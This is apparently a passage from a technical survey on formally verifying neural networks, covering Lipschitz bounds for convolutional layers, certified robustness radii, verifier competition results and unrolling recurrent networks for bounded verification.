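*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves a bound that corrects the circular norm for zero padding, and *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts all the circular singular values. The correction is often small. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) compares the two kinds of padding and finds that the gap grows with the kernel, shrinks as the image grows, and is small for the layers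 of ResNet18.

A stride greater than 1 skips some output positions, which removes rows from the layer's matrix. Removing rows cannot raise the spectral norm, so the norm for stride 1 is still a valid upper bound, though perhaps a loose one. The Fourier argument no longer gives the singular values directly, because different waves can have the same values at the remaining positions.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) tests two upper bounds on random kernels. For 3 by 3 kernels with 64 channels and stride 2, the true norm is 38.14, the paper's own bound is 46.72 and an earlier bound, F4, is 53.85. With stride 4, the 3 by 3 windows don't overlap, and both bounds are essentially exact. For 512 channels, though, the computed value of F4 is 89.98, which is below the true norm of 90.12, probably because the iterative calculation stopped before it had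 converged. This error is harmless in training, but a verifier would need to rule it out.

### Semidefinite bounds

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a loose bound even when each norm is exact. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Both hidden neurons receive the input with weight −1, and the output is the second neuron minus the first. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. But the two neurons affect the output in opposite directions, and the slope of each activation function lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot change faster than the input and the true bound is at most 1.

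Semidefinite programming can find this bound. If a neuron's input changes by $p$ and its output by $q$, a slope between 0 and 1 implies $q(p - q) \ge 0$. In the example, let the network's input change by $d$ and the outputs of the hidden neurons by $q_1$ and $q_2$. Then

$$d^2 - (q_2 - q_1)^2 - 2\big[q_1(-d - q_1) + q_2(-d - q_2)\big] = (d + q_1 + q_2)^2 \ge 0$$

The expression in square brackets is never negative, so $(q_2 - q_1)^2 \le d^2$, which proves that $L = 1$ is valid. The factor 2 is a multiplier. In a larger network each neuron has its own multiplier, and a solver looks for multipliers that keep the whole quadratic expression non-negative for the smallest possible $L$. The non-negativity condition is a linear matrix inequality.

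*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states this method, called LipSDP, for activation functions with slopes in any given range. The original 2019 version also allowed multipliers that link different neurons. Pauli and colleagues point out that this construction was incorrect, and later work uses only one multiplier per neuron.

LipSDP's matrix grows with the depth of the network. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a newer method, ECLipsE, works through the layers one at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth. But even one layer is a problem for a converted convolution, because a layer that maps 32 channels of 32 by 32 values to 32 channels of the same size would need a matrix inequality with 65,536 rows.

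### A convolution as a dynamical system

Weight sharing removes the dependence on the size of the image. Pauli and Gramlich (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, treat a convolution over a sequence as a system that moves along it and remembers the last few inputs. For the kernel $y_j = x_j + 2x_{j-1}$, the memory is just the previous pixel. Control theorists bound such systems with a storage function, which acts like a store of energy. Here $6x_j^2$ works, because at every position

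$$6x_j^2 \le 6x_{j-1}^2 + 9x_j^2 - y_j^2$$

The right side exceeds the left by $2(x_j - x_{j-1})^2$. When we add the inequalities for all positions, the stored amounts cancel except at the two ends. The memory starts at zero and the final amount cannot be negative, so $\sum y_j^2 \le 9 \sum x_j^2$ and $L = 3$ is valid. This bound agrees with the spectral norm from the Fourier transform, but here one inequality covers strips of every length, with zero padding included.

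*Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems* (Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to images. The system has two memories, one passing information along the rows and the other along the columns, each with its own storage function. As in the one-dimensional case, the inequality is the same at every pixel, so the solver needs to check it only once, and the resulting bound holds for images of any size.

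*State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* (2024) shows that the memories need only $c_{in} r_1 + c_{out} r_2$ numbers, where $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output channels and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the kernel's height and width, each minus one. A 3 by 3 kernel with 32 input and 32 output channels needs 128 numbers. Adding the input and output channels gives a matrix inequality with 192 rows, compared with 65,536 after conversion.

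Pauli, Allgöwer and Gramlich (2024) lose some tightness by using the same multipliers at every position. The converted network can have a different multiplier for each neuron, so it can yield a tighter bound, but they report that this approach runs out of memory. Linear bound propagation has no such trade-off, because both forms of the network give the same bounds.

*LipKernel* applies these inequalities during training. Its formulas turn numbers that can take any value into kernels that always satisfy the inequality for a chosen $L$, so ordinary training methods can adjust the numbers without violating it. The trained network uses standard convolutions, and its layers may have stride, zero padding and pooling. Earlier networks of this kind built their convolutions from Fourier transforms, which made them slower to run and limited them to circular padding. Pauli and colleagues note that a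 low $L$ makes the network more robust but limits the functions it can represent.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant gives a robustness proof with one line of arithmetic. Let the margin $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the second highest for an image $x_0$. If the vector of scores moves by a distance $\delta$, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\delta$. The label therefore stays the same for every image within a distance

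$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

of $x_0$, not counting the boundary. Once $L$ is known, certifying another image takes one run of the network and a division.

Suppose the margin is 3 and the network has four layers, each with spectral norm 2.5. The product of the norms is $L \approx 39$, so $r \approx 0.054$. This allows one pixel to change by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image may change by $\epsilon$, the distance can reach $28\epsilon$, so the certificate covers only $\epsilon \approx 0.0019$, about half a grey level out of 255. With $L = 1$ and the same margin, it would cover 19 grey levels. Scaling down the last layer would not achieve this, because it reduces the margin and $L$ by the same factor, so training has to raise the ratio of the margin to $L$.

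Local proofs on ordinarily trained networks can cover changes much larger than half a grey level. GPUPoly's proofs, for example, cover changes of eight grey levels on MNIST. The comparison is rough because the norms above are made up, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

A global bound has to cover the network's steepest behaviour anywhere. In the two-position network at the start of this section, both neurons stay inactive when each pixel of the strip 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 changes by up to 0.1, so a local proof shows that $y$ is always 0 for these inputs. The smallest valid $L$ for this network is still $\sqrt2$, because $y$ changes that fast near other strips. The product of the norms is looser again, at $\sqrt6$, because multiplying them means assuming that the worst input for one layer produces the worst input for the next. The certificate is also loose when the query limits each pixel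 separately, because it has to cover a ball large enough to reach the corners of the box of allowed images, and most of that ball lies outside the box.

Training with a Lipschitz bound narrows the gap because it favors networks whose margins are large compared with $L$. For a network trained without such a bound, a verifier could compute a Lipschitz constant that holds only near $x_0$, using the narrower range of slopes that each neuron can have there. But those ranges differ from position to position, so a single inequality would no longer cover the whole image.

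## Whether conversion is what makes convolutional networks hard to verify

One explanation for why verifiers struggle with convolutional networks is the size of the converted matrix, which can have a hundred million entries where the kernels have under a thousand weights. The other is the number of unstable neurons, which conversion does not change. Ostrovsky and colleagues support both explanations in the same paper. They say that conversion slows verification by making the network larger, but also that case splitting is often the most time-consuming part of verification.

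The two costs multiply. A complete verifier divides a query into cases and computes bounds for each one, so its running time is roughly

$$T \approx S \cdot c$$

where $S$ is the number of cases and $c$ is the time per case. Building the matrix raises $c$. Unstable neurons raise $S$, which in the worst case doubles with each one. Suppose a tool stops building the matrix and handles each case ten times faster. In the worst case, it can then cope with only three more unstable neurons in the same time, because three doublings already multiply $S$ by eight. On real queries $S$ usually grows more slowly, so the speed-up is worth more. Memory is different, because a matrix that does not fit stops the tool before it reaches the first case.

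If the matrix is the main reason verification is hard, a network should become much easier to verify once a tool works with the kernels directly. Allowing larger pixel changes should make little difference, because the matrix stays the same. If unstable neurons are the main reason, the size of the pixel changes and the training method should matter a great deal, and even small fully connected networks should sometimes be hard to verify.

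### One network in both forms

The cleanest test would run one complete verifier on the same network with and without the matrix. The closest comparison is between CNN-Cert and Fast-Lin. Boopathy and colleagues claim only that conversion "may lose efficiency" if the software is not fully optimised for it. Their caution is justified, because CNN-Cert was 3 to 13 times as fast as Fast-Lin with full matrices but slower than Fast-Lin with sparse matrices on the largest networks. Neither program splits cases, so these timings measure $c$ alone. In the worst case, two to four additional unstable neurons would cancel a speedup of 3 to 13 times.

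Memory limits conversion more firmly. The photograph classifier VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, whose matrices would have about 15 billion non-zero entries in total, counted in the same way as for the CIFAR-10 layers earlier. Stored in sparse form, these matrices would take roughly 120 gigabytes, while the kernels take 59 megabytes. With the zeros stored too, the matrix for the second layer alone would take 41 terabytes. At this size, a tool that runs on a single graphics processor has to use the convolution itself.

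### One architecture, different difficulty

Other experiments vary the difficulty while the layers, and so the matrix, stay the same size. On network B from the CNN-Abs tests, plain Marabou solved nearly every query at the smallest pixel change but fewer than one in ten at the largest. Larger pixel changes widen the neurons' intervals, so more of the intervals contain zero. Training also affects difficulty. GPUPoly was far faster on the ResNet18 trained for provable robustness than on the one trained against attacks, even though the former was tested with pixel changes about 16 times as large.

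More evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six convolutional classifiers trained for provable robustness. Three use a design called CNN-7 and three use a wider version of it. For each network, α,β-CROWN tried to settle 10,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query:

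| Images | Largest pixel change | Timeouts, CNN-7 | Timeouts, wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks share a design, but verification timed out only a fifth as often on the one for 8/255. Some of the difference comes from that network's lower accuracy (57% against 84%), because an image that the network misclassifies needs no proof. But even as a share of correctly classified images, timeouts fell from 7.9% to 2.3%. Widening a network adds weights and neurons, and it more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. So neither the size of the matrix nor the total number of neurons predicts the difficulty. The number of unstable neurons might predict it, since training for larger changes tends to leave fewer of them, but Ladner and colleagues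 do not report that number.

A VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter changes the number of unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove. A small example shows how this is possible. Take a neuron whose input $s$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that it is always active and outputs $s$. The network could instead compute

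$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - s) + 2$$

This also equals $s$, but both ReLUs are unstable, and at $s = 2$ the triangle relaxation allows the expression to reach 2.5. The benchmark's own rewriting may differ in detail. The change adds very few weights to the network but gives a verifier two more neurons to split.

α,β-CROWN solved all 120 Relusplitter queries and proved 96 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, proved only 28. It computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN but never splits cases, so the way the tools represent convolutions cannot explain the gap. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, although these networks are small.) The results mix original and rewritten networks, so they do not show how much difficulty the rewriting added.

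Fully connected networks also help test whether conversion causes the difficulty, because they need none. One benchmark uses networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and at most 1.1 million weights. With about half a minute per query, the best tools left 28 of 180 queries unsolved. But four leading tools solved all 32 queries on another set of networks, which have up to 67 million weights, many of them zero. These networks consist of parallel branches, which the benchmark stacks into fully connected layers, much as a converter does with a convolution. They have only two inputs, so a tool can divide the input range instead of splitting neurons.

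### Competition results on convolutional networks

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026 with 2,344 points. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. (Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code.) The table gives the share of queries that each of these tools solved in 2026 on seven convolutional benchmarks:

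| Benchmark | Weights | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Metaroom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 79% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
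| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89% | 68% | 55% |
| CNN-7 | not given | 60 | 63.3% | 55% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The benchmarks' creators chose queries by difficulty, so these rows are not a controlled comparison of sizes. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. For CNN-7, they included 18 queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. The Metaroom queries allow only tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. None of the four tools lost points for a wrong answer on these benchmarks, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample.

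Even so, VGG16 shows that a very large network can be easier to verify than a much smaller one. Its 18 queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved every property. The network has about 13.5 million ReLUs, so the tool cannot have split more than a tiny fraction of them. The weight count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to convert, because about 90% of VGG16's weights belong to its fully connected layers, which need no conversion.

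On another benchmark, a simplified YOLO object detector, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. On a benchmark of three traffic sign classifiers that use the sign function instead of the ReLU, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 queries.

The leading tools pass bounds or sets through the network layer by layer. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA, which can store its coefficients as patches. PyRAT uses zonotopes, while NeuralSAT combines over-approximation with a search method, taken from logic solvers, that learns from failed cases. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, but its published description does not cover how it stores convolutions. Two lower-placed tools, NNV and nnenum, use ImageStars. Both teams listed VGG16 among their benchmarks, but neither tool appears in the VGG16 results, which omit any tool that timed out on every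 query.

For the 2026 competition, the nnenum team reduced the memory that convolutions need, but gave no measurements. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a technique that discards parts of a case once it has ruled them out. They reported that it could more than halve the running time on one kind of control problem. α,β-CROWN already works with kernels and still left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries unsolved, so using kernels does not by itself make a network easy to verify.

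### A shortcut through the fully connected layers

*Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, avoids the computation needed to verify convolutional layers by verifying only the fully connected ones. (The paper is undated, but its newest dated reference is from 2018.) The tool runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and stores the resulting features, which are the inputs to the fully connected layers. It then uses Reluplex to check whether changing each feature by up to $\delta$ can change the label. On one handwritten 6, the label stayed constant for $\delta = 0.2$, but at 0.3 Reluplex found features that the network classified as a 5.

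This check cannot prove robustness to pixel changes, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features. Suppose two pixels are both 0.5, and a network computes the feature

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - 4x_2 + 1)$$

and answers "yes" when $f$ is at least 0.5. The stored feature is 1. The answer stays "yes" for every $f$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the check succeeds with $\delta = 0.2$. But the pixels 0.4 and 0.6 give $f = 0.2$, and the answer becomes "no". A change of 0.1 in each pixel was enough.

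To turn the check into a proof, a verifier must first show that the features of every allowed image lie inside the box. That requires bounding the convolutional layers, which Conv-Reluplex does not do. CNN-Abs also runs its solver on only the last layers at first, but it is sound because it has already computed those bounds.

A failed check does not disprove robustness either, because the box can contain combinations of features that no image produces. Conv-Reluplex therefore tries to work backwards from the counterexample to an image. At a max pooling layer, it lowers every value that exceeds the new pooled value and leaves the rest unchanged. At a convolution followed by a ReLU, it looks for inputs that give each positive output exactly and make the weighted sum at most zero wherever the output is zero. If no inputs satisfy these conditions, it discards the counterexample.

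The pooling step does not always work. If a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new pooled value is 7, the step leaves the window unchanged, so pooling it still gives 6. Even when the whole procedure produces an image with the right features, that image may be far from the original, because its pixels only have to lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues note that their altered image of the digit 6 is very noisy, though a person can still read it.

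The recovered images are more useful for training. After Xu and colleagues added some of them to the training set, the network's accuracy on other images of this kind rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 95%. But the method did not scale, even though it left out the convolutional layers. Xu and colleagues say that it handles only fairly small networks, and that networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, have too many nodes.

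### Which cost dominates

The representation of the layers strongly affects the running time and memory use of incomplete verifiers that never split cases. On ordinary processors, sparse matrices can compete with kernels for networks with tens of thousands of neurons. Full matrices become impractical at about the size of CIFAR-10 networks. For a network like VGG16, even sparse matrices are too large for most graphics processors.

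Unstable neurons are the main difficulty for complete verifiers on small networks. Marabou failed on most queries for network B at the largest pixel change, even though the network's matrices easily fit in memory. Conversion matters least for solvers based on linear programming, which receive the same equations whether or not the network is converted.

The time per case and the number of cases both matter for complete verification of medium-sized networks, such as the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. Working with the kernels lets a tool check more cases within the 100-second limit per query, but whether a proof finishes in that time still depends mainly on how many cases the unstable neurons create.

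## Unrolling a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps

Conversion also works for a recurrent network, as long as we choose the number of steps first. Unrolling makes one copy of the network per step and feeds the hidden state of each copy into the next. For the plain recurrent network defined earlier and a sequence of $T$ items, the copies compute

$$h_1 = f(Wx_1 + Hh_0 + b), \quad h_2 = f(Wx_2 + Hh_1 + b), \quad \dots, \quad h_T = f(Wx_T + Hh_{T-1} + b)$$

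The unrolled network is feedforward. It takes all $T$ items at once and gives the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length $T$. As with a converted convolution, any existing feedforward verifier can therefore check it, and the verifier's proofs and counterexamples also hold for the recurrent network on sequences of that length.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that training also commonly uses unrolling to compute gradients. When Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) presented their own method in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, unrolling was the only other general approach to verifying recurrent networks that they knew of.

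### Five steps by hand

Jacoby and colleagues use a toy network with one hidden neuron, whose output is simply its hidden state:

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The network keeps a running total that never falls below zero. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within the first five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3.

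Unrolling turns the question into one about five ReLUs in a row, with five separate inputs. Since $h_{t-1}$ is never negative,

$$\max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t) \le h_{t-1} + \max(0, x_t) \le h_{t-1} + 3$$

Each step adds at most 3, so the outputs are at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the answer is no. Five inputs of 3 reach 15. Interval bounds on the unrolled network give the same limits, so a verifier can prove this property without splitting cases.

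Intervals are not always enough. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with two inputs $a_t$ and $b_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(b_t - a_t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_t + b_t) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Interval bounds allow $z$ to grow by 1 at every step, so they cannot prove that $z_3 \le 2$. But $b_t - a_t$ is never larger than $a_t + b_t$, so $z$ is always 0, which an exact solver establishes when run on the unrolled network.

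### Recurrent agents in an environment

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) applies unrolling to a recurrent network, called the agent, that acts in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on all the observations so far. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the next observation. Even a single starting state can lead to a long chain of dependent decisions, and the query covers a set of starting states.

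Their tool, RNSVerify, checks two kinds of property:

- After exactly $k$ steps, a condition $C$ holds. For instance, a cart is at most 10 units from the start of its track after five steps.
- A condition $C_2$ holds at some point within $k$ steps, and $C_1$ holds at every step before that.

To check an "after $k$ steps" property, RNSVerify encodes the starting states, observations, unrolled network and environment as one mixed-integer linear program, then uses a solver to search for a run that ends with $C$ false. If there is none, the property holds. For a "within $k$ steps" property, it advances one step at a time and keeps only the runs that have not yet satisfied $C_2$. The property holds once no runs remain, and fails if a remaining run violates $C_1$ or lasts all $k$ steps.

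Each ReLU in the program needs a binary variable $\delta$. A standard encoding of $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, where $s$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, is

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge s, \qquad r \le u\,\delta, \qquad r \le s - \ell\,(1 - \delta)$$

These constraints force $r = s$ when $\delta = 1$ and $r = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. The toy network has five steps and needs one such variable for each.

### Where the later inputs wait

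In a strictly layered network, all the inputs enter at the first layer, but the input for step 5 isn't used until the fifth copy. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of passing it through the earlier layers. "Input on start" multiplies every input by $W$ immediately and passes the products along. "Input on demand" passes the raw inputs along and multiplies each one by $W$ only at the copy that uses it.

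The methods differ in how many nodes they need to store inputs until they are used. The network in the experiments has 2 inputs and 16 hidden units, so carrying one time step's input through one layer takes 16 nodes with input on start and 2 with input on demand. By the methods' definitions, an eight-step unrolling has 576 hidden nodes with input on start and 184 with input on demand. In both cases, only 128 of these compute the recurrent network's hidden states.

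The waiting values must bypass the ReLUs. In the toy network, the inputs 2 and −1 should give $h_2 = 1$, but a ReLU would change the waiting −1 to 0 and the result to 2. Akintunde and colleagues say that these values pass through unchanged, which the equivalence they prove requires, but their formal definition, read literally, applies a ReLU to every hidden node.

### Balancing a pendulum

The experiments used a simulated pendulum that the agent tries to keep upright by pushing left or right at each step. It starts upright or leaning very slightly to the right, possibly already moving further right. The property says that after $n$ steps it leans no more than an angle $\epsilon$ to the left. For $\epsilon = \pi/10$, the sizes and solving times on a laptop were:

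| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Seconds, input on start | Seconds, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 | 10.04 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 |

Akintunde and colleagues found that input on demand was clearly faster on longer runs. Over the four values of $\epsilon$ they tried, it was slower in five of 32 tests, all with two or three steps and by fractions of a second, although they conclude that it is faster in all cases.

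The drop from 32 seconds at seven steps to 0.7 at eight is harder to interpret. Perhaps the property fails at eight steps and the solver happened to find a counterexample early. These times therefore only weakly support the paper's claim that the tool "scales well with the number of steps".

The counterexamples were still informative. For three steps and $\epsilon = \pi/70$, RNSVerify returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it left three times in a row, without trying to correct the fall, until the pendulum passes the limit.

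Linear constraints cannot express the motion of a pendulum exactly, so Akintunde and colleagues replaced it with a ReLU network that approximates it. They report no bound on the approximation error, so their proofs hold for the approximate pendulum but may not hold for the simulated one.

### Unrolling the same steps again and again

The number of variables in the table grows much faster than the number of steps. Eight steps need 18 times as many variables as one step with input on demand, and 41 times as many with input on start. This is because RNSVerify adds a new unrolling to the program for each action, with length 1 for the action at step 1, length 2 for the action at step 2, and so on. By step 8 the program contains $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ copies of the recurrent step, although eight would be enough.

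Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, remove this repetition by defining the hidden state at each step from the previous hidden state, which is already in the program. They present this encoding as an alternative to unrolling because unrolling makes the feedforward network very large. But their program still has separate variables for every step, so in the sense used here it still unrolls the network, but only once. The number of variables grows only linearly with the horizon, and the answer stays exact.

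The 2023 encoding was much faster when Hosseini and colleagues compared the encodings on an agent with two recurrent layers of 32 units that lands a simulated spacecraft. The property limits the craft's tilt after a given number of steps. RNSVerify's approach took about 23 seconds for one step and between 7,972 and 8,649 seconds for five, and at six steps it exceeded the 10,000-second time limit. The 2023 encoding took about 80 seconds for five steps and between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds for ten. When bound propagation first removed the binary variables of stable neurons, ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds.

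Even so, the time for the 2023 encoding nearly doubled with each added step from five to ten. A more efficient encoding makes longer horizons practical, but ten steps is still a short run for a controller.

### The size of the unrolled network

Jacoby and colleagues trained networks of about 220 neurons to recognise speakers from recordings, a task where sequences can run to hundreds of steps. Copying such a network 180 times gives

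$$220 \times 180 = 39{,}600$$

neurons, which is far more than complete verifiers can usually handle. RNSVerify failed to finish a 180-step query within 24 hours on an even smaller network.

For some queries, an exact solver needs fewer than 39,600 neurons. Most of these neurons are in the five ordinary layers after the recurrent part, and the recurrent layers have at most eight memory units each. If the query concerns only the final output, the solver needs the ordinary layers only in the last copy. A network with one recurrent layer of eight units then needs $8 \cdot 180 + 5 \cdot 32 = 1{,}600$ ReLUs. That is about five times as many as in an ACAS Xu network, and the recurrent ones form a chain 180 layers deep. A query about the output at every step needs the ordinary layers in every copy.

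*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unrolling as effective but exponential in the horizon length. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially, although the size of the network can stay proportional to the horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of activation patterns a solver may have to consider. Incomplete verifiers avoid these case splits, but their relaxation errors can compound from one step to the next, as *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out.

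Verification becomes harder still when the environment can react in several ways. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that checking properties with a fixed horizon is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their agents are feedforward, so this difficulty does not come from recurrence.

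### Same weights, different patterns

All the copies have the same weights, but an exact solver can rarely reuse its analysis of one copy for another. Each copy receives a different input and hidden state, so the same neuron can be active in one copy and inactive in another. A similar problem arises with the positions of a convolution.

In the toy network, an input of 0.5 always makes the neuron active. An input of −3 makes it inactive if the earlier inputs were also 0.5 or −3, because the running total is then at most 2. Choosing between these two inputs at each step can therefore produce all $2^5 = 32$ activation patterns. The range of the ReLU's input also grows, from between −3 and 3 at the first step to between −3 and 15 at the fifth, so a bound that the solver proves for one copy may be false for the next.

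The toy network does have a shortcut. Its state depends only on the inputs since the neuron was last inactive, so

$$h_5 = \max(0,\ x_5,\ x_4 + x_5,\ \dots,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$$

and the 32 patterns produce only six different formulas. With several hidden units that feed into each other, there is generally no such simplification.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, ran into this problem in a network with just seven hidden units. The network models how people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and it runs for 110 steps. They computed the exact set of reachable hidden states as a collection of polytopes. Every step applies the same weights, but the ReLUs can split each polytope into several pieces, one per activation pattern, with a different linear map for each piece. Seven units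 allow up to 128 patterns per step, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Intervals were enough to settle 19 of the 30 queries about whether the network decides correctly. Exact polytopes settled four of the remaining 11 within 100 minutes each, and exact star sets settled three. In some of the failures, the polytopes had about 100,000 faces after 15 steps. A query over many steps can therefore be hard even when the network is small.

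### Step 181

The other limit of unrolling is that each proof covers only a fixed number of steps, however much computing power is available. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a recurrent network as an infinite family of feedforward networks, one for each length. Unrolling produces one member of that family, so a proof for 180 steps does not show that the property holds at step 181. A property can fail at the first step past the proof. The toy network's output, for example, cannot reach 16 within five steps, but six inputs of 3 take it to 18.

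A proof about the output after exactly 180 steps does not cover shorter sequences either. To cover every length up to 180, a verifier has to check the output at each step, as the toy query does, or run a separate query for each length.

Unrolling a network over a fixed number of steps is enough for some uses. If a system rejects recordings longer than a set limit, a proof for every length up to that limit covers everything the system will process, provided the solver can finish. A controller that runs until someone switches it off has no such limit. Hosseini and colleagues note that, for a property that must always hold, checking a fixed number of steps can find a violation but cannot show that there is none.

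## Bounding recurrent and gated cells step by step

Exact solvers can check only short runs of small recurrent networks. An incomplete verifier can go further by unrolling the network and propagating linear bounds through the copies without splitting cases. Researchers have proved robustness this way for a network with four recurrent layers of 256 units each, while the exact methods in the previous section struggled with 64 units or fewer. But these proofs fail more often on longer sequences, because the error in the bounds at each step feeds into the next.

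### How the error builds up

Interval bounds can go badly wrong even without activation functions. Take a state with two units that rotates by 45 degrees at every step:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}h_{t-1}$$

If both units start between −1 and 1, the possible states fill a square. Each step rotates the square without changing its size, but the interval bound for each new unit adds the largest contributions of both old units, which gives a radius of $(1+1)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$ after one step. The bound encloses the tilted square in a larger upright one, and the next step rotates that larger square. The radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step, so after 20 steps the interval for each unit is $[-1024, 1024]$. By then the true set has made two and a half full turns and again fills the original square.

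Linear bounds avoid this growth. A backward pass multiplies the coefficients by the rotation matrix 20 times, which gives $h_{20} = -h_0$ exactly, so each unit lies between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are also exact here because they track how the two units depend on the same starting values.

Activation functions bring the error back. In the example by Hosseini and colleagues in the previous section, the state $z_t$ is always 0, but interval bounds let it grow by 1 per step. The triangle relaxation gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_t - a_t) \le (b_t - a_t + 1)/2$, so the amount that one step adds is at most

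$$\frac{b_t - a_t + 1}{2} - (a_t + b_t) = \frac12 - \frac{3a_t}{2} - \frac{b_t}{2} \le \frac12$$

The linear bound on $z_t$ therefore grows by ½ per step and reaches 10 after 20 steps, which is half the interval bound of 20 but still far from 0.

How fast the error grows depends on how much of it each step passes on. Suppose each step adds a new error $e$. If each step also passes on half the accumulated error, the total never exceeds $2e$. If each step passes on all the accumulated error, as in this example, the total after $T$ steps is $Te$. If each step amplifies the accumulated error, the total grows exponentially.

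### Gated cells

Many recurrent networks in use are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM carries a cell state $c_t$ from step to step as well as the hidden state $h_t$. At each step it computes four vectors, $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$. Each has the form $Wx_t + Hh_{t-1} + b$, with its own weights and bias. Then

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t) \odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t) \odot \tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t) \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

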